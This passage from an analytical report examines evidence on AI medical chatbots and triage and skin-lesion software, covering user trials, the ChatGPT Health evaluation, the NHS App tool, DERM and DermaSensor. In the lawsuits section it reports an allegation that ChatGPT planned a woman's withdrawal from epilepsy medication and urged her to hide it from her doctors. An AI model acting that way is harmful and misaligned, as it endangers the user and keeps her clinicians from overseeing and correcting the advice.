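The models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the whole scenario, but mentioned one in only about 69% of their conversations with participants. Incomplete questions or poor replies caused this drop of about 26 percentage points. Participants then named a relevant condition in their answers at least 34 points less often than the models had mentioned one. In about half of the conversations in which the model mentioned a relevant condition, if not more, the participant did not go on to name one.

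Some participants may have understood the advice and not bothered to type out every condition, so the loss at the last stage may be overstated. But the control group gave its answers in the same format and still named more. Command R+ also mentioned relevant conditions slightly more often than the other models, yet its users named the fewest.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and in 9 of those 16 the participant never added any more. One person with the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Participants could have copied the missing details from the written description of the illness in front of them. A real patient has no such description and must also work out which sensations are symptoms.

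Some participants asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to discuss. A doctor would normally have asked about other symptoms first. When patients use a chatbot without a clinician, the chatbot has to ask about them instead.

The models also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, the model began with a correct answer but added wrong ones after the participant supplied more details. In two others, it focused on one phrase that had little to do with the problem, such as "Saudi Arabia". One reply recommended that a person in Britain call a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

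Two participants with the headache scenario both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and discomfort in bright light, but GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency in response to very similar messages, but only the second participant mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. Sudden onset is an important warning sign of a bleed, so its omission may explain the worse advice. Even without that detail, a severe headache with a stiff neck is alarming enough that GPT-4o should at least have asked how it started.

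Other participants corrected the software. One, whose scenario involved kidney stone pain, noticed that Llama 3 had misinterpreted the symptoms and steered the conversation back to a correct conclusion. People without medical training can evidently catch some errors, particularly when the errors concern something they know about themselves.

### Whether patients can tell good advice from bad

Errors in the medical advice are harder for patients to spot. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant. Participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have produced a list with about 34% relevant conditions, so the participants' own selection improved on that by less than five percentage points. Some of the conditions they listed may have been their own ideas,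 so this is an imperfect test of how well they judged the advice.

Participants were more confident in their correct choices of action than in their incorrect ones, so they had some sense of when they were right. But at least two judged the advice by how the software presented it, and one explained a decision by writing that "the AI seemed pretty confident". More usefully, another withheld a detail and later used it to check the conditions the model had suggested.

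High satisfaction with a health chatbot is weak evidence that it helps patients or is safe. GPT-4o users were more willing than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, although they were no better at choosing what to do and named fewer relevant conditions. Patients are also less able to notice a wrong answer than the nurses and physicians in the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, who accepted half of the wrong recommendations.

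The trial by Bean and colleagues did not measure over-reliance directly. Participants gave no answer before they consulted a model, so nobody knows which of them abandoned a right choice because of it. GPT-4o alone chose the best course of action in 65% of cases, so its users would have done considerably better by giving it the whole scenario and copying its choice. For these models and scenarios, people seem to have lost more by failing to get or use good advice than by following bad advice. This might not hold for patients who are frightened or who want permission to stay at home.

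### Newer models and tests without patients

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models are about two years old. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its consumer app in February 2026. Newer models have more medical knowledge and might generate better questions, which could reduce the losses at the start of a conversation. Patients would still have to answer those questions and act sensibly on the reply. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit.

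Their other experiments give reasons for doubt. They tested the models on 236 questions from medical licensing exams about the same conditions as the scenarios. The models usually scored above 60%, which is roughly the human pass mark. But those scores had little relation to how well people did with the models' help. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

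A company might instead test a chatbot on simulated patients played by a second language model. When Bean and colleagues tried this, the simulated patients chose the best course of action in 57% of cases and named a relevant condition in 61%, well above the results for real people. They also behaved far too uniformly. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. Their results only weakly predicted how well real participants chose an action, and did not predict how well they named conditions.

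The trial also has weaknesses. Its participants were healthy people paid £2.25 to imagine they were ill. Someone with real chest pain might take more care over the conversation, or be too distressed to describe the pain well. The scenarios mostly involved common conditions, which people could recognise or look up without a chatbot. Chatbots might be more helpful with rare diseases, or make different errors.

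### Too much care and too little

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT for medical questions that lets users connect their health records. In February, Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine published an evaluation of how well it triages, or decides how urgently a person needs care and where. The school's own account, Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, describes the study as the first independent evaluation of ChatGPT Health.

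*Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, a commentary from the American Academy of Family Physicians, describes the method. Clinicians wrote 60 patient descriptions covering 21 areas of medicine. The researchers presented each in 16 variations and compared the 960 answers with the judgement of three physicians, who had classed the cases as non-urgent, semi-urgent, urgent or emergency.

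The evaluation found two kinds of error:

- **Over-triage**, or recommending more urgent care than the patient needs, occurred in 65% of the non-urgent cases.
- **Under-triage**, or recommending less urgent care than the patient needs, occurred in 52% of the emergencies.

The under-triaged emergencies included diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, and impending respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours for patients who should have gone straight to an emergency department, according to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*. It did well on textbook emergencies such as a stroke or a severe allergic reaction. The 52% figure could therefore be much higher or lower with a different share of obvious emergencies.

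ChatGPT Health also did well on the semi-urgent and urgent cases, which suggests that it tends to give moderate answers. Software that advised everyone to see a doctor within a day or two would be nearly right about these cases, but it would send every patient with a trivial complaint to a doctor and delay every emergency. ChatGPT Health distinguished between cases better than that, but its errors followed a similar pattern. Making the software more cautious across the board would catch more emergencies but send even more people to care they do not need, just as lowering a GP's referral threshold would.

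Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's advice shifted towards less urgent care when the description minimised the symptoms, with an odds ratio of 11.7. If the chance of such a shift were 10% with a neutral description, it would be about 57% with a minimising one. Patients often play down their symptoms because they are embarrassed or hope that nothing is wrong, and an experienced doctor learns to allow for this. Messages directing users to crisis support also appeared inconsistently when the patient had suicidal thoughts. The study found no significant effect of the patient's race or gender.

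In some answers, the explanation and the recommendation did not match. Digital Health Insights (2026) describes a case in which ChatGPT Health explained the danger of a patient's signs of early respiratory failure, then advised waiting. A GP would probably notice the contradiction, but a patient may read only the recommendation or assume it already accounts for the danger.

Suppose 1,000 people consult such a system, 700 with non-urgent problems and 10 with emergencies. At the evaluation's error rates, 455 people would be advised to seek more care than they need, and about 5 people with emergencies would get advice that delayed their treatment. The numbers of extra appointments and people harmed would differ, because some patients would ignore the advice and some with emergencies would have waited anyway. The evaluation's 960 answers came from only 60 basic cases, and no patients took part,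 so it measured only errors in the software's answers. Real use would add errors from incomplete questions and misread answers.

### Lawsuits over advice to stay at home

In July 2026, Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI over advice that he says nearly killed him. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, he alleges that in 2025 ChatGPT, using GPT-4o, treated his dizziness and unstable blood pressure as fairly minor, suggested that he rest in a recliner, and told him his condition would be serious only after eight to ten more episodes. A couple of weeks later he had a massive pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block the arteries of the lungs. He also claims that one of his doctors blamed his immobility, and that ChatGPT had reassured him about a pain in his groin hours before the embolism.

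OpenAI replied that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care, and that blaming chatbots alone is misguided. The claims of harm come from one side of a legal dispute and cannot be used to estimate how often such harm occurs.

Legal Newsline's *Pastor says ChatGPT medical advice nearly killed him* reports on a complaint that alleges Winters had shared laboratory results and scans with ChatGPT, and that it had diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure. Even with this information, ChatGPT allegedly explained the groin pain, when it began, as part of an existing account of a sensitive gut and pelvis, whereas a new doctor might have started again from the symptoms. A chatbot that remembers a patient's history may give better advice, but it can also carry an early mistake into every later conversation.

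A later lawsuit concerns a 31-year-old woman with epilepsy who died after she stopped her medication. IBTimes UK reports that her parents allege ChatGPT planned the withdrawal and urged her to hide it from her doctors. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and noted that it has discontinued the model. This too is only an allegation, but if it is true, she had doctors who could not correct the advice because they did not know about it.

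### The NHS App triage tool

The NHS plans to offer AI triage to everyone who uses its app. NHS England announced the rollout in July 2026, after a trial at Wealden Ridge Medical Partnership, a rural practice in Sussex with 23,000 patients. The tool, called My NHS GP, asks patients about their problem, adapts its questions to their answers and can request photographs. It may then recommend a GP appointment, a pharmacy, A&E, a community service or self-care.

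Patients in the trial of the NHS App's AI triage tool used it with some clinician oversight. The software summarises the patient's problem and symptoms, a clinician reviews the summary, and the practice then phones or texts the patient with the next steps, according to HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026). UKNIP's *Health Secretary Defends NHS AI Triage Rollout to 200000 Patients* adds that clinicians review all the tool's advice during the trial and can override it.

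NHS England describes the final arrangement less clearly, saying that the tool either directs patients "to the most appropriate service" or gives clinicians the information they need to set priorities. If the tool could send a patient to a pharmacy without anyone at the practice looking at the case, it would be much more like a consumer chatbot.

A clinician who reviews the tool's advice can catch a wrong recommendation, but is less likely to notice that the patient's description was incomplete. If the man with the mole does not mention that it has grown, and the tool does not ask, the GP reads a summary of an itchy brown mole. A careful GP might ring him or look closely at the photograph, but one with 60 summaries to get through might accept the tool's suggestion that he go to a pharmacy. According to UKNIP, Dennis Reed of Silver Voices, a group that represents older people, warned that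 patients who are in pain or confused might misreport their symptoms.

The published result from Sussex is a 29% fall in the number of people queuing on the phone, with patient satisfaction unchanged. In LBC's *AI triage tool unveiled as part of NHS app*, health secretary James Murray described this as a fall of "about a third" in calls during the 8am rush, when patients compete for that day's appointments. But a queue can shrink by a much larger percentage than the number of calls. Suppose 60 people ring at 8am and the practice can answer 20 of them at once, leaving 40 waiting. If 12 people use the app instead, 28 are left waiting. The queue has fallen by 30% and calls by 20%, but 60 people still want help from the practice.

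The evidence behind the 29% is also thin. Trust the Evidence's *Statistics, claims and AI* quotes NHS England's press office as saying that the figure came from an internal evaluation of the practice's phone data. The evaluation compared monthly averages for December 2024 to April 2025, before the tool was introduced, with those for the same months a year later. Using the same months avoids comparing winter with summer, but one winter can bring more illness than another, and the practice may have changed its staffing or phone system. The evaluation did not compare the practice with others that did not have the tool.

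Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* notes that NHS England has not published how many patients used the tool, whether they switched from phoning to online requests, or whether the practice's total workload fell. According to Trust the Evidence's *The Miracle Statistic Revisited*, a preprint on the pilot reports how often the AI and GPs agreed, interview findings and patient satisfaction, but has no data on phone queues. Agreement with GPs is relevant to safety, but it depends on both having enough information, since a GP and the software can agree about a patient who left out the most important symptom.

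Even if the 29% is accurate, it measures only phone demand on a GP practice, not hospital referrals or missed disease. Referrals might fall if the tool diverts people whom a GP would otherwise have sent to hospital, or rise if easier access brings in people who would have given up on the phone queue, some of whom may have a serious illness.

NHS England intends to extend the tool to more than 200,000 patients within a year and to all users of the NHS App by April 2028. HTN reports that the first of these expansions will be in London. Patients will still be able to phone or visit their practice. Many may prefer to, since only 49% of people in a Health Foundation survey cited by Pulse said they would be willing to use the tool. Other AI triage software is already widely used. Digital Health's *AI tool allows a million patients to book appointments via NHS App* reports that one such product,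 Smart Triage, covers about three million patients at more than 200 practices and groups of practices.

Researchers at the University of Oxford and RAND Europe are evaluating how the NHS uses AI for triage. RAND's *Using AI to support triage and navigation in the NHS* states that little is known about what works, for whom and in what circumstances. The NHS cannot find this out from phone records; it would need to follow up the people the software directs to a pharmacy or self-care and count how many later turn out to have needed a doctor.

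## How many referrals the systems save

Researchers can test medical software alone on cases with known diagnoses, which shows how many patients it would keep out of hospital if everyone followed its advice. They can also give clinicians stored or invented cases and record whether the software changes their choices. Neither method changes any patient's care, so measuring the referrals saved requires counting the patients a working service sends to a specialist and comparing that with the number it would have sent without the software.

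The number of referrals saved can vary widely. At one hospital, the autonomous system DERM correctly cleared 73% of the lesions that needed no referral, but the service discharged only 19% of its patients before a hospital dermatologist reviewed them. In a simulation, American primary care doctors caught more cancers with the handheld device DermaSensor but also referred more harmless lesions.

### How DERM discharges a patient

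DERM is used after a GP has made an urgent suspected cancer referral. The patient goes to a photography clinic, where a clinical photographer or healthcare assistant records the medical history and photographs the lesion with a smartphone, including a close-up through a dermoscopic lens. They also check that the lesion is eligible. DERM cannot assess lesions that are ulcerated, too big for the lens or hidden by hair, tattoos or scars. It also cannot assess lesions on the palms, soles or genitals, or under a nail. According to the company's NHS data, which NICE cites, about 25% of lesions on the urgent pathway are ineligible.

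DERM then sorts the close-up into one of seven classes, from melanoma to benign. It reports the most serious diagnosis that passes its threshold, which may not be the most likely one. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a lesion that DERM labels melanoma because it passes the melanoma threshold, although it is probably a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless warty growth. With this rule, DERM misses fewer cancers but also clears fewer harmless lesions.

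Patients can leave the urgent pathway only if DERM labels all of their lesions benign. Other patients go to a hospital dermatologist. An optional check of benign results before patients go home is called a "second read".

GPs decide to refer before DERM is used, so its savings do not depend on whether they follow advice. Its results therefore cannot predict what would happen if GPs used the software to decide whether to refer. GPs might also refer more patients if they know that software will filter their referrals, and a count that starts after the referral would miss that increase.

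### Accuracy of the two versions

Thomas and colleagues examined DERM's performance at hospitals in Birmingham and West Suffolk between July 2021 and October 2022. DERM's maker, Skin Analytics, replaced version A with version B in April 2022. Some of the researchers work for the company, and the data come from its own monitoring programme.

| Version and hospital | Melanomas labelled melanoma | Cancers labelled cancer | Lesions needing no referral labelled benign |
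|---|---|---|---|
| A, Birmingham | 95.0% (133 of 140) | 96.0% (722 of 752) | 49.4% |
| A, West Suffolk | 97.0% (32 of 33) | 99.3% (149 of 150) | 40.7% |
| B, Birmingham | 100% (58 of 58) | 98.9% (178 of 180) | 73.4% |
| B, West Suffolk | 100% (18 of 18) | 100% (68 of 68) | 70.1% |

Version B cleared far more harmless lesions and apparently missed no cancers. It mislabelled two cancers as Bowen's disease, a very early skin cancer, so those patients still saw a specialist. The perfect scores for melanoma are based on small numbers, and the true rate in Birmingham could be as low as about 94%.

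After the update, DERM also missed a larger share of the lesions that needed referral, which the table does not show. Thomas and colleagues included precancerous lesions as well as cancers in this group, and the share that DERM flagged fell from 93.4% to 87.4% in Birmingham and from 94.9% to 89.5% in West Suffolk. Version B therefore probably gained some of its extra discharges by labelling more precancers benign.

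Dermatologists judged many of the harmless lesions by eye, without a biopsy, and could see DERM's result when they did so. If DERM and the dermatologist both dismissed a cancer, the study would count it as a correct clearance. The sensitivity figures could therefore be too high, although no patient discharged after an assessment by version A or B had returned with a cancer in the same lesion by the time of the analysis.

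Later company figures are similar. NICE reports a sensitivity of 97% for cancer and 95% for melanoma in data on 85,955 lesions, but only 27,747 of these had been assessed by a recent version in hospital services and had outcomes usable in the calculation. *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 poster written entirely by company staff, gives sensitivities between 94.6% and 98.1%, depending on the type of lesion.

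### From 73% of lesions to 19% of patients

The same study also recorded what happened to patients. Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions for referral*, recalculated some of the study's figures as shares of everyone on the pathway, including people whose lesions DERM could not assess. The two sources show how version B's accuracy affected discharges.

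| | Birmingham | West Suffolk |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions needing no referral that DERM labelled benign | 73% | 70% |
| All lesions with a known outcome that DERM labelled benign | 55% | 47% |
| Patients assessed by DERM whom it marked for discharge | 41% | 25% |
| All patients on the pathway whom it marked for discharge | 31% | 21% |
| All patients discharged at the second read | 19% | 11% |

The first drop occurs because specificity excludes lesions that need referral, and DERM labels few of those benign. The next is partly due to patients with several lesions, who can leave the pathway only if DERM clears every one. The lesion figures also exclude some patients, such as those still waiting for a diagnosis. The share falls again when it includes patients DERM could not assess, who made up 25% of the pathway in Birmingham and 17% in West Suffolk.

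The last drop is due to the second read, in which a dermatologist working with Skin Analytics overturned 588 of DERM's 1,486 discharges in Birmingham and 146 of 297 in West Suffolk. Hospital dermatologists later discharged 270 of these 734 patients and found no skin cancer in any of the 734.

Thomas and colleagues conclude that hospitals could safely drop the second read for low-risk lesions. On version B's figures, that would have raised discharges to 31% of patients in Birmingham and 21% in West Suffolk. The second read was more useful with version A, when it overturned 583 discharges and 12 of those patients had skin cancer. Version B may be better at recognising such cancers, but even if the hospital missed none, finding no cancers among 734 patients is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%.

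The counts also lack a baseline. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that neither hospital had reliable figures for discharges or biopsies before DERM arrived, so they could not say how these had changed. The service also saved less than it may seem. A hospital dermatologist remotely reviewed photographs of the patients who stayed on the pathway and could discharge them before any face-to-face appointment. Many of the patients discharged at the second read might therefore have avoided a hospital visit without DERM. In those cases DERM saved the hospital a remote review, but some of that specialist work had moved to the company's dermatologist, who looked at the same photographs.

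NICE gives a price of £30 per referral for DERM, plus £17 for a second read by the company's dermatologist. At those prices, the version B service would have cost about £150 for each patient discharged in Birmingham and about £270 in West Suffolk. Without the second read, it would have cost about £70 and £120. These rough figures ignore discounts and the cost of the photography clinic, which a hospital would need for remote reviews anyway.

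### The estimate that DERM could halve referrals

Walton and colleagues estimated that DERM, used autonomously, would send 47.7% of the lesions it assesses to a dermatologist and discharge the other 52.3%. They calculated this from data that Skin Analytics supplied on patients in Birmingham and London. In the pooled data, DERM detected 96.1% of cancers at a specificity of 65.4%.

Per 1,000 lesions, DERM would discharge 523, of which about eight would be cancers. Most of these would be basal cell carcinomas, but about two would be melanomas or squamous cell carcinomas. Of the 477 lesions it would send to a dermatologist, 306 would not need a referral. DERM would also classify many basal cell carcinomas as something more serious, which would turn routine referrals into urgent ones.

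The 52% estimate is much higher than the share of patients that either hospital discharged. It covers only eligible lesions, so if a quarter of all lesions are ineligible, it falls to about 39% of the total. Walton and colleagues also assumed that every patient would go home or be treated locally unless DERM labelled the lesion as a cancer or Bowen's disease. Thomas and colleagues describe a stricter service, which kept patients on the urgent pathway if DERM found an actinic keratosis (a rough, sun-damaged patch that can turn into cancer) or an unusual mole. A hospital could get closer to halving its referrals by sending these patients home or having them treated locally, but it would have to accept the risk that some of the labels were wrong.

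Doctors may not let AI discharge that many patients on its own. Walton and colleagues describe a Leicestershire survey in which only 17% of consultants agreed that no dermatologist needed to check the lesions DERM had labelled benign. The response rate is unknown, so the consultants who answered may have had stronger views than their colleagues. Walton and colleagues also warn that using DERM may slow diagnosis.

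Walton and colleagues published their assessment in February 2026, but they wrote the original version for NICE's committee and searched the literature in November 2023, so it is not a second opinion on NICE's 2025 decision. The published version leaves out data that were confidential in the original, including the results of the second read in Leicestershire.

### A count by hospital and university researchers

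In *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026) followed the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at a dermatology department in north-west England, over three months from November 2024. The researchers all worked for the NHS, a university or a research institute. At this department, patients whom DERM did not clear usually went straight to a face-to-face appointment, so a discharge was more likely to save a hospital visit than in Birmingham or West Suffolk.

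The service discharged 274 of the 1,230 lesions (22.3%) before a face-to-face appointment, and Earnshaw and colleagues count these as appointments saved by the AI. But an independent dermatologist reviewed every planned discharge, as well as 208 lesions whose images DERM could not use. The dermatologist discharged 231 of the 311 reviewed lesions for which DERM had suggested a diagnosis. The other 43 discharges apparently came from the lesions with unusable images, so the dermatologist made them from photographs without DERM's help. Excluding those 43 leaves 18.8% of the lesions, almost the same share as in Birmingham.

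The reviewer sent the remaining 80 lesions to a face-to-face appointment, and four that DERM had labelled benign were cancer (one squamous cell carcinoma and three basal cell carcinomas). Without the review, the service could have discharged up to 311 lesions (25%), including the four cancers. Earnshaw and colleagues conclude that removing the human check may be premature. Thomas and colleagues, by contrast, found no cancers among version B's overturned discharges, though four cancers in 311 lesions is a small number for estimating a rate.

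DERM labelled three more cancers, including an invasive melanoma, as actinic keratoses. These patients still got an appointment because that label kept them on the pathway. In a service that treated such patients locally, as Walton and colleagues assume in their estimate, they might have waited much longer for a diagnosis.

Earnshaw and colleagues also report a specificity of only 21% for DERM, far below the figures from Birmingham and West Suffolk. They calculated it almost entirely from lesions that DERM had flagged and a dermatologist then chose to biopsy. This group included few of the harmless lesions that DERM had correctly cleared, so the 21% does not show how many referrals DERM could save.

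Extra procedures later could also offset a saved appointment. DERM gave the exact diagnosis in 28.6% of 318 biopsied lesions, compared with 61.6% for the dermatologists, partly because it reports the most serious possibility. A dermatologist who sees "melanoma" on the screen may be more inclined to cut out a harmless mole. Some clinicians interviewed for an evaluation that NICE cites worried that this could increase biopsies, while others thought DERM had reduced them.

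### NICE's conditional recommendation

On 1 May 2025, NICE said the NHS could use DERM for three years while the company and hospitals collect more evidence. Hospitals can pay for it from core NHS funds. The recommendation covers only adults on the urgent skin cancer pathway whose photographs go to a remote dermatology (teledermatology) service, so it does not cover GPs using DERM to decide whether to refer.

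NICE requires a healthcare professional to review the results of people with black or brown skin, and hospitals to monitor DERM's accuracy regularly and add further checks where necessary. The company must confirm each year that researchers are collecting the evidence as planned, and NICE can withdraw the recommendation if they are not. After the three years, NICE will decide whether the NHS should use DERM routinely.

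The evidence on darker skin is limited because skin cancer is less common in people with darker skin. One of the main studies included no one with black skin, and in another, people with black skin made up 1% of participants. The company's data included no missed cancers in people with brown or black skin, but NICE's committee considered the numbers too small to be sure.

The other evidence gaps directly concern savings. NICE wants to know how many benign lesions DERM identifies, how many patients still need a face-to-face appointment and how many lesions are eligible, each compared with teledermatology alone. The comparison matters because dermatologists can also keep people out of hospital by reviewing photographs. NICE cites two studies by Marsden and colleagues that compared DERM with dermatologists.

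| | Cancers detected | Harmless lesions cleared |
|---|---|---|
| DERM | 94.0% | 73.3% |
| Dermatologists viewing photographs | 97.0% | 71.9% |
| DERM, in the other study | 96.0% | 45.0% |
| Dermatologists seeing patients in person | 93.8% | 77.4% |

DERM and the dermatologists viewing photographs cleared almost the same share of harmless lesions. A hospital that already uses teledermatology would therefore send about as many patients to face-to-face appointments after adding DERM, but its dermatologists would spend less time reviewing photographs. A hospital that still sees every urgent patient in person could save many more appointments, but it might get most of that benefit by having dermatologists review photographs first.

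Estimates of the share of harmless lesions that teledermatology correctly clears range from 35% in DERM pilot studies to 84.3% in a Cochrane systematic review. DERM would save many appointments if the true figure is near 35%, but could add some if it is near 84%. In its own economic model, Skin Analytics used a specificity of 42% for DERM, well below the best published results. NICE concluded that DERM might be cost-effective compared with face-to-face assessment, but was less certain about the comparison with teledermatology.

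Patients who leave the urgent pathway may also need care elsewhere. DERM recognises only a few kinds of harmless lesion, so a patient with an inflamed rash-like patch could learn that it is not cancer without finding out what it is. A dermatologist might have diagnosed and treated it at the first appointment. If the patient then joins the routine waiting list, a routine appointment replaces the urgent one. Lay members of NICE's committee also feared that patients cleared by software alone would not trust the result and would go back to their GP. A count that stops when patients leave the urgent pathway omits both these routine appointments and the GP visits.

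Skin Analytics reports a more favourable figure on its website. According to a September 2026 headline on its page *NHS England South East roll out AI skin cancer checks* (2026), DERM freed up "62% more dermatologist capacity" in an evaluation by Chelsea and Westminster Hospital. If this means that dermatologists can deal with 162 patients in the time they used to need for 100, each patient takes 38% less of their time. That would be a large gain in capacity, but it does not mean that referrals fell by 62%. In October 2026, Skin Analytics announced that the NHS in south-east England was rolling DERM out across the region, which the company calls the largest deployment of autonomous medical AI in NHS history. If hospitals there record appointments, biopsies and return visits before DERM arrives, those records could provide the baseline that earlier counts lacked.

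### DermaSensor before the referral

A doctor uses DermaSensor during the consultation, so its effect on referrals depends on whether the doctor follows its result. Patient Care Online's *Joint FDA Studies Show DermaSensor Device Reduces Missed Skin Cancers* (2025) reports that, in the device's main study, researchers at 22 primary care sites tested it on 1,579 suspicious lesions, 224 of them cancers, from 1,005 patients. The manufacturer, also called DermaSensor, lists industry funding in its trial registration.

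*Learnings from the first AI-enabled skin cancer device for primary care* (Venkatesh, Kadakia and Gilbert, 2024) compares the device's sensitivity of 95.5% with 83% for primary care doctors. With that sensitivity and a specificity of 20.7%, the device would have shown "Monitor" for about 280 of the study's 1,355 harmless lesions and 10 of its 224 cancers. Even if doctors had planned to refer every lesion and then followed the device every time, they would have avoided only 18% of referrals. Doctors already decide not to refer many lesions, so the real saving would be smaller, or there might be none.

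*DERM-SUCCESS FDA Pivotal Study* (Ferris, Jaklitsch and colleagues, 2025) tested how the device's result changed doctors' decisions. In the study, 108 primary care doctors judged 100 stored cases, giving a diagnosis and a management decision before and after seeing the result. With the device, they chose to refer 91.4% of cancers, up from 82.0%, but correctly chose not to refer 32.4% of harmless lesions, down from 44.2%. Both changes were statistically significant.

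Referrals therefore rose. Applying each set of rates to 1,000 lesions, 14% of them cancers as in the main study, gives an estimate of the effect.

| Per 1,000 suspicious lesions | Doctor alone | Doctor with the device | Device followed every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers referred | 116 | 130 | 136 |
| Cancers not referred | 26 | 12 | 6 |
| Harmless lesions referred | 479 | 580 | 680 |
| All referrals | 595 | 710 | 816 |

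With the device, the doctors would make about 19% more referrals, including roughly eight extra referrals of harmless lesions for each additional cancer caught. Following the device more closely would catch a few more cancers and increase referrals further. Doctors who over-relied on DermaSensor would therefore mostly send too many people to hospital, whereas the usual worry is that a system reassures too readily. The calculation combines rates from different sets of cases, so the direction and rough size of the effect are more reliable than the exact numbers.

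Part of the improvement came from doctors distinguishing cancers from harmless lesions better, but most of it may have come from their referring more readily. Under the bell-curve model used earlier for GPs' decisions, doctors without the device could have caught about 89% of the cancers by lowering their cut-off for referral until they referred as many harmless lesions as they did with it. The device would then account for only the last two or three percentage points. This is a rough estimate from average results, and individual doctors may have responded very differently.

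A later simulation, with more melanomas, had a similar result. In *Enhancing Diagnostic Precision in Primary Care*, Seiverling, Shah and colleagues (2025) showed 118 primary care doctors 50 cancers and 50 harmless lesions, first without and then with the device's result. The share of melanomas the doctors referred rose from 70.2% to 79.1%, and the share of other skin cancers from 80.9% to 87.6%. They also referred more harmless lesions, as their specificity (the share of harmless lesions they did not refer) fell by 5.6 percentage points to 38.6%. The paper describes this as no significant decrease because the fall was within a margin the researchers had set in advance. DermaSensor paid Seiverling for work on the study, and two of her co-authors advise the company.

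All the lesions in Seiverling and colleagues' study had already been suspicious enough for a doctor to biopsy them. The doctors taking part would probably have found it easier to dismiss the ordinary moles that make up much of everyday practice. They also worked from photographs and had no waiting list or worried patient to consider, so referrals in a real surgery might rise by more or less than these studies suggest.

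Patient Care Online reports the rise in sensitivity found by Ferris and colleagues and adds that the device could reduce unnecessary biopsies. It leaves out the fall in specificity, which could increase them. Venkatesh and colleagues are more cautious and want the FDA to monitor whether false alarms lead to unnecessary care. They cite MelaFind, an earlier device for dermatologists that detected 98.3% of melanomas but had a specificity of only 9.9%. Its maker withdrew it from sale, partly because it led to unnecessary biopsies.

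This evidence does not show that DermaSensor saves referrals. It could still save some for a doctor who currently refers almost every suspicious lesion, because a "Monitor" result would give that doctor a reason not to refer a few patients. A trial in working practices could test this by comparing the device's effect across doctors with different prior referral rates.

### Referrals outside dermatology

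Studies in other specialties, too, can measure something other than referrals. Venkatesh and colleagues mention autonomous software that screens for diabetic eye disease in primary care, and cite a randomised trial in which such software increased the productivity of a specialist clinic. Productivity, the amount of care a clinic provides with its staff and time, can rise while the number of referrals stays the same, for example if software screens out patients with healthy eyes and the clinic fills their places with people who need treatment.

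Whether referrals should fall depends on what the software looks for. A high-street optometrist who is unsure about a retinal scan may refer the patient to be safe, so software that correctly identified a harmless change could prevent a hospital visit. But software that helps a GP detect heart failure might increase referrals by finding people whose breathlessness the GP had put down to age or weight. If it worked well, those extra referrals would be its main benefit. Counting only total referrals would make the first system look successful and the second wasteful, so a study would also need to record how many of the referred patients had the disease.

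### Asking a specialist instead

A GP who is unsure about a patient can also ask a hospital specialist through Advice and Guidance, an NHS service that England expanded in April 2026. The specialist may suggest a treatment, ask for tests or recommend a referral. A dermatologist, for example, can consider a photograph alongside the patient's history and explain what the GP should watch for. The GP still makes the decision and, as with software, could follow wrong advice.

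The mole in the opening consultation already qualifies for an urgent referral, so the GP should not wait for an answer from Advice and Guidance. The service is better suited to a lesion that scores only one or two points on NICE's checklist but still worries the GP.

When GPs can ask specialists for advice, the referrals saved are as hard to count as those saved by software. Suppose GPs send 100 questions and the specialists settle 60 of them without a referral. The service might report 60 referrals saved. But if the GPs would have managed 20 of those 60 patients themselves, and 5 of the other 40 need a referral a few months later anyway, the service has saved 35. Savings are also hard to count when specialists can send back referrals GPs have already made, because a patient whose referral comes back may be referred again or may give up.

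The specialists also have to answer all 100 questions. If an answer takes 5 minutes and an appointment takes 15, they spend 500 minutes on advice to avoid 525 minutes of appointments. Thirty-five patients avoid a trip to hospital, but the specialists save only 25 minutes. An autonomous system that needed no second read could save both the trips and the specialists' time, which is its main advantage over asking a dermatologist. If a specialist has to check every patient the software would send home, much of that advantage disappears.

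## Weighing missed disease against avoided referrals

A count of avoided referrals does not show whether they were worth the cancers missed. None of the studies described so far counted both avoided referrals and missed cancers among real patients whose GPs used skin software to decide whether to refer them. The invented cohort below illustrates how the two are connected. It combines the software's accuracy with the way GPs changed their plans in the experiment by Micocci and colleagues. It does not estimate what would happen in the NHS.

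### A cohort of 10,000 lesions

Suppose GPs assess 10,000 suspicious lesions, of which 600 (6%) are cancer and 9,400 are harmless. The GPs choose a plan for each lesion, see the software's label and may then change the plan. In the experiment, the share of GPs with the right plan changed as follows.

| Lesion | Advice | Change in right plans |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Right | +22 points |
| Harmless | Wrong | −28 points |
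| Cancer | Right | 0 |
| Cancer | Wrong | −30 points |

The figures for right advice come from everyday lesions, and each figure for wrong advice comes from a single lesion. For simplicity, the calculation counts every wrong plan for a harmless lesion as an unnecessary referral and every wrong plan for a cancer as a missed cancer.

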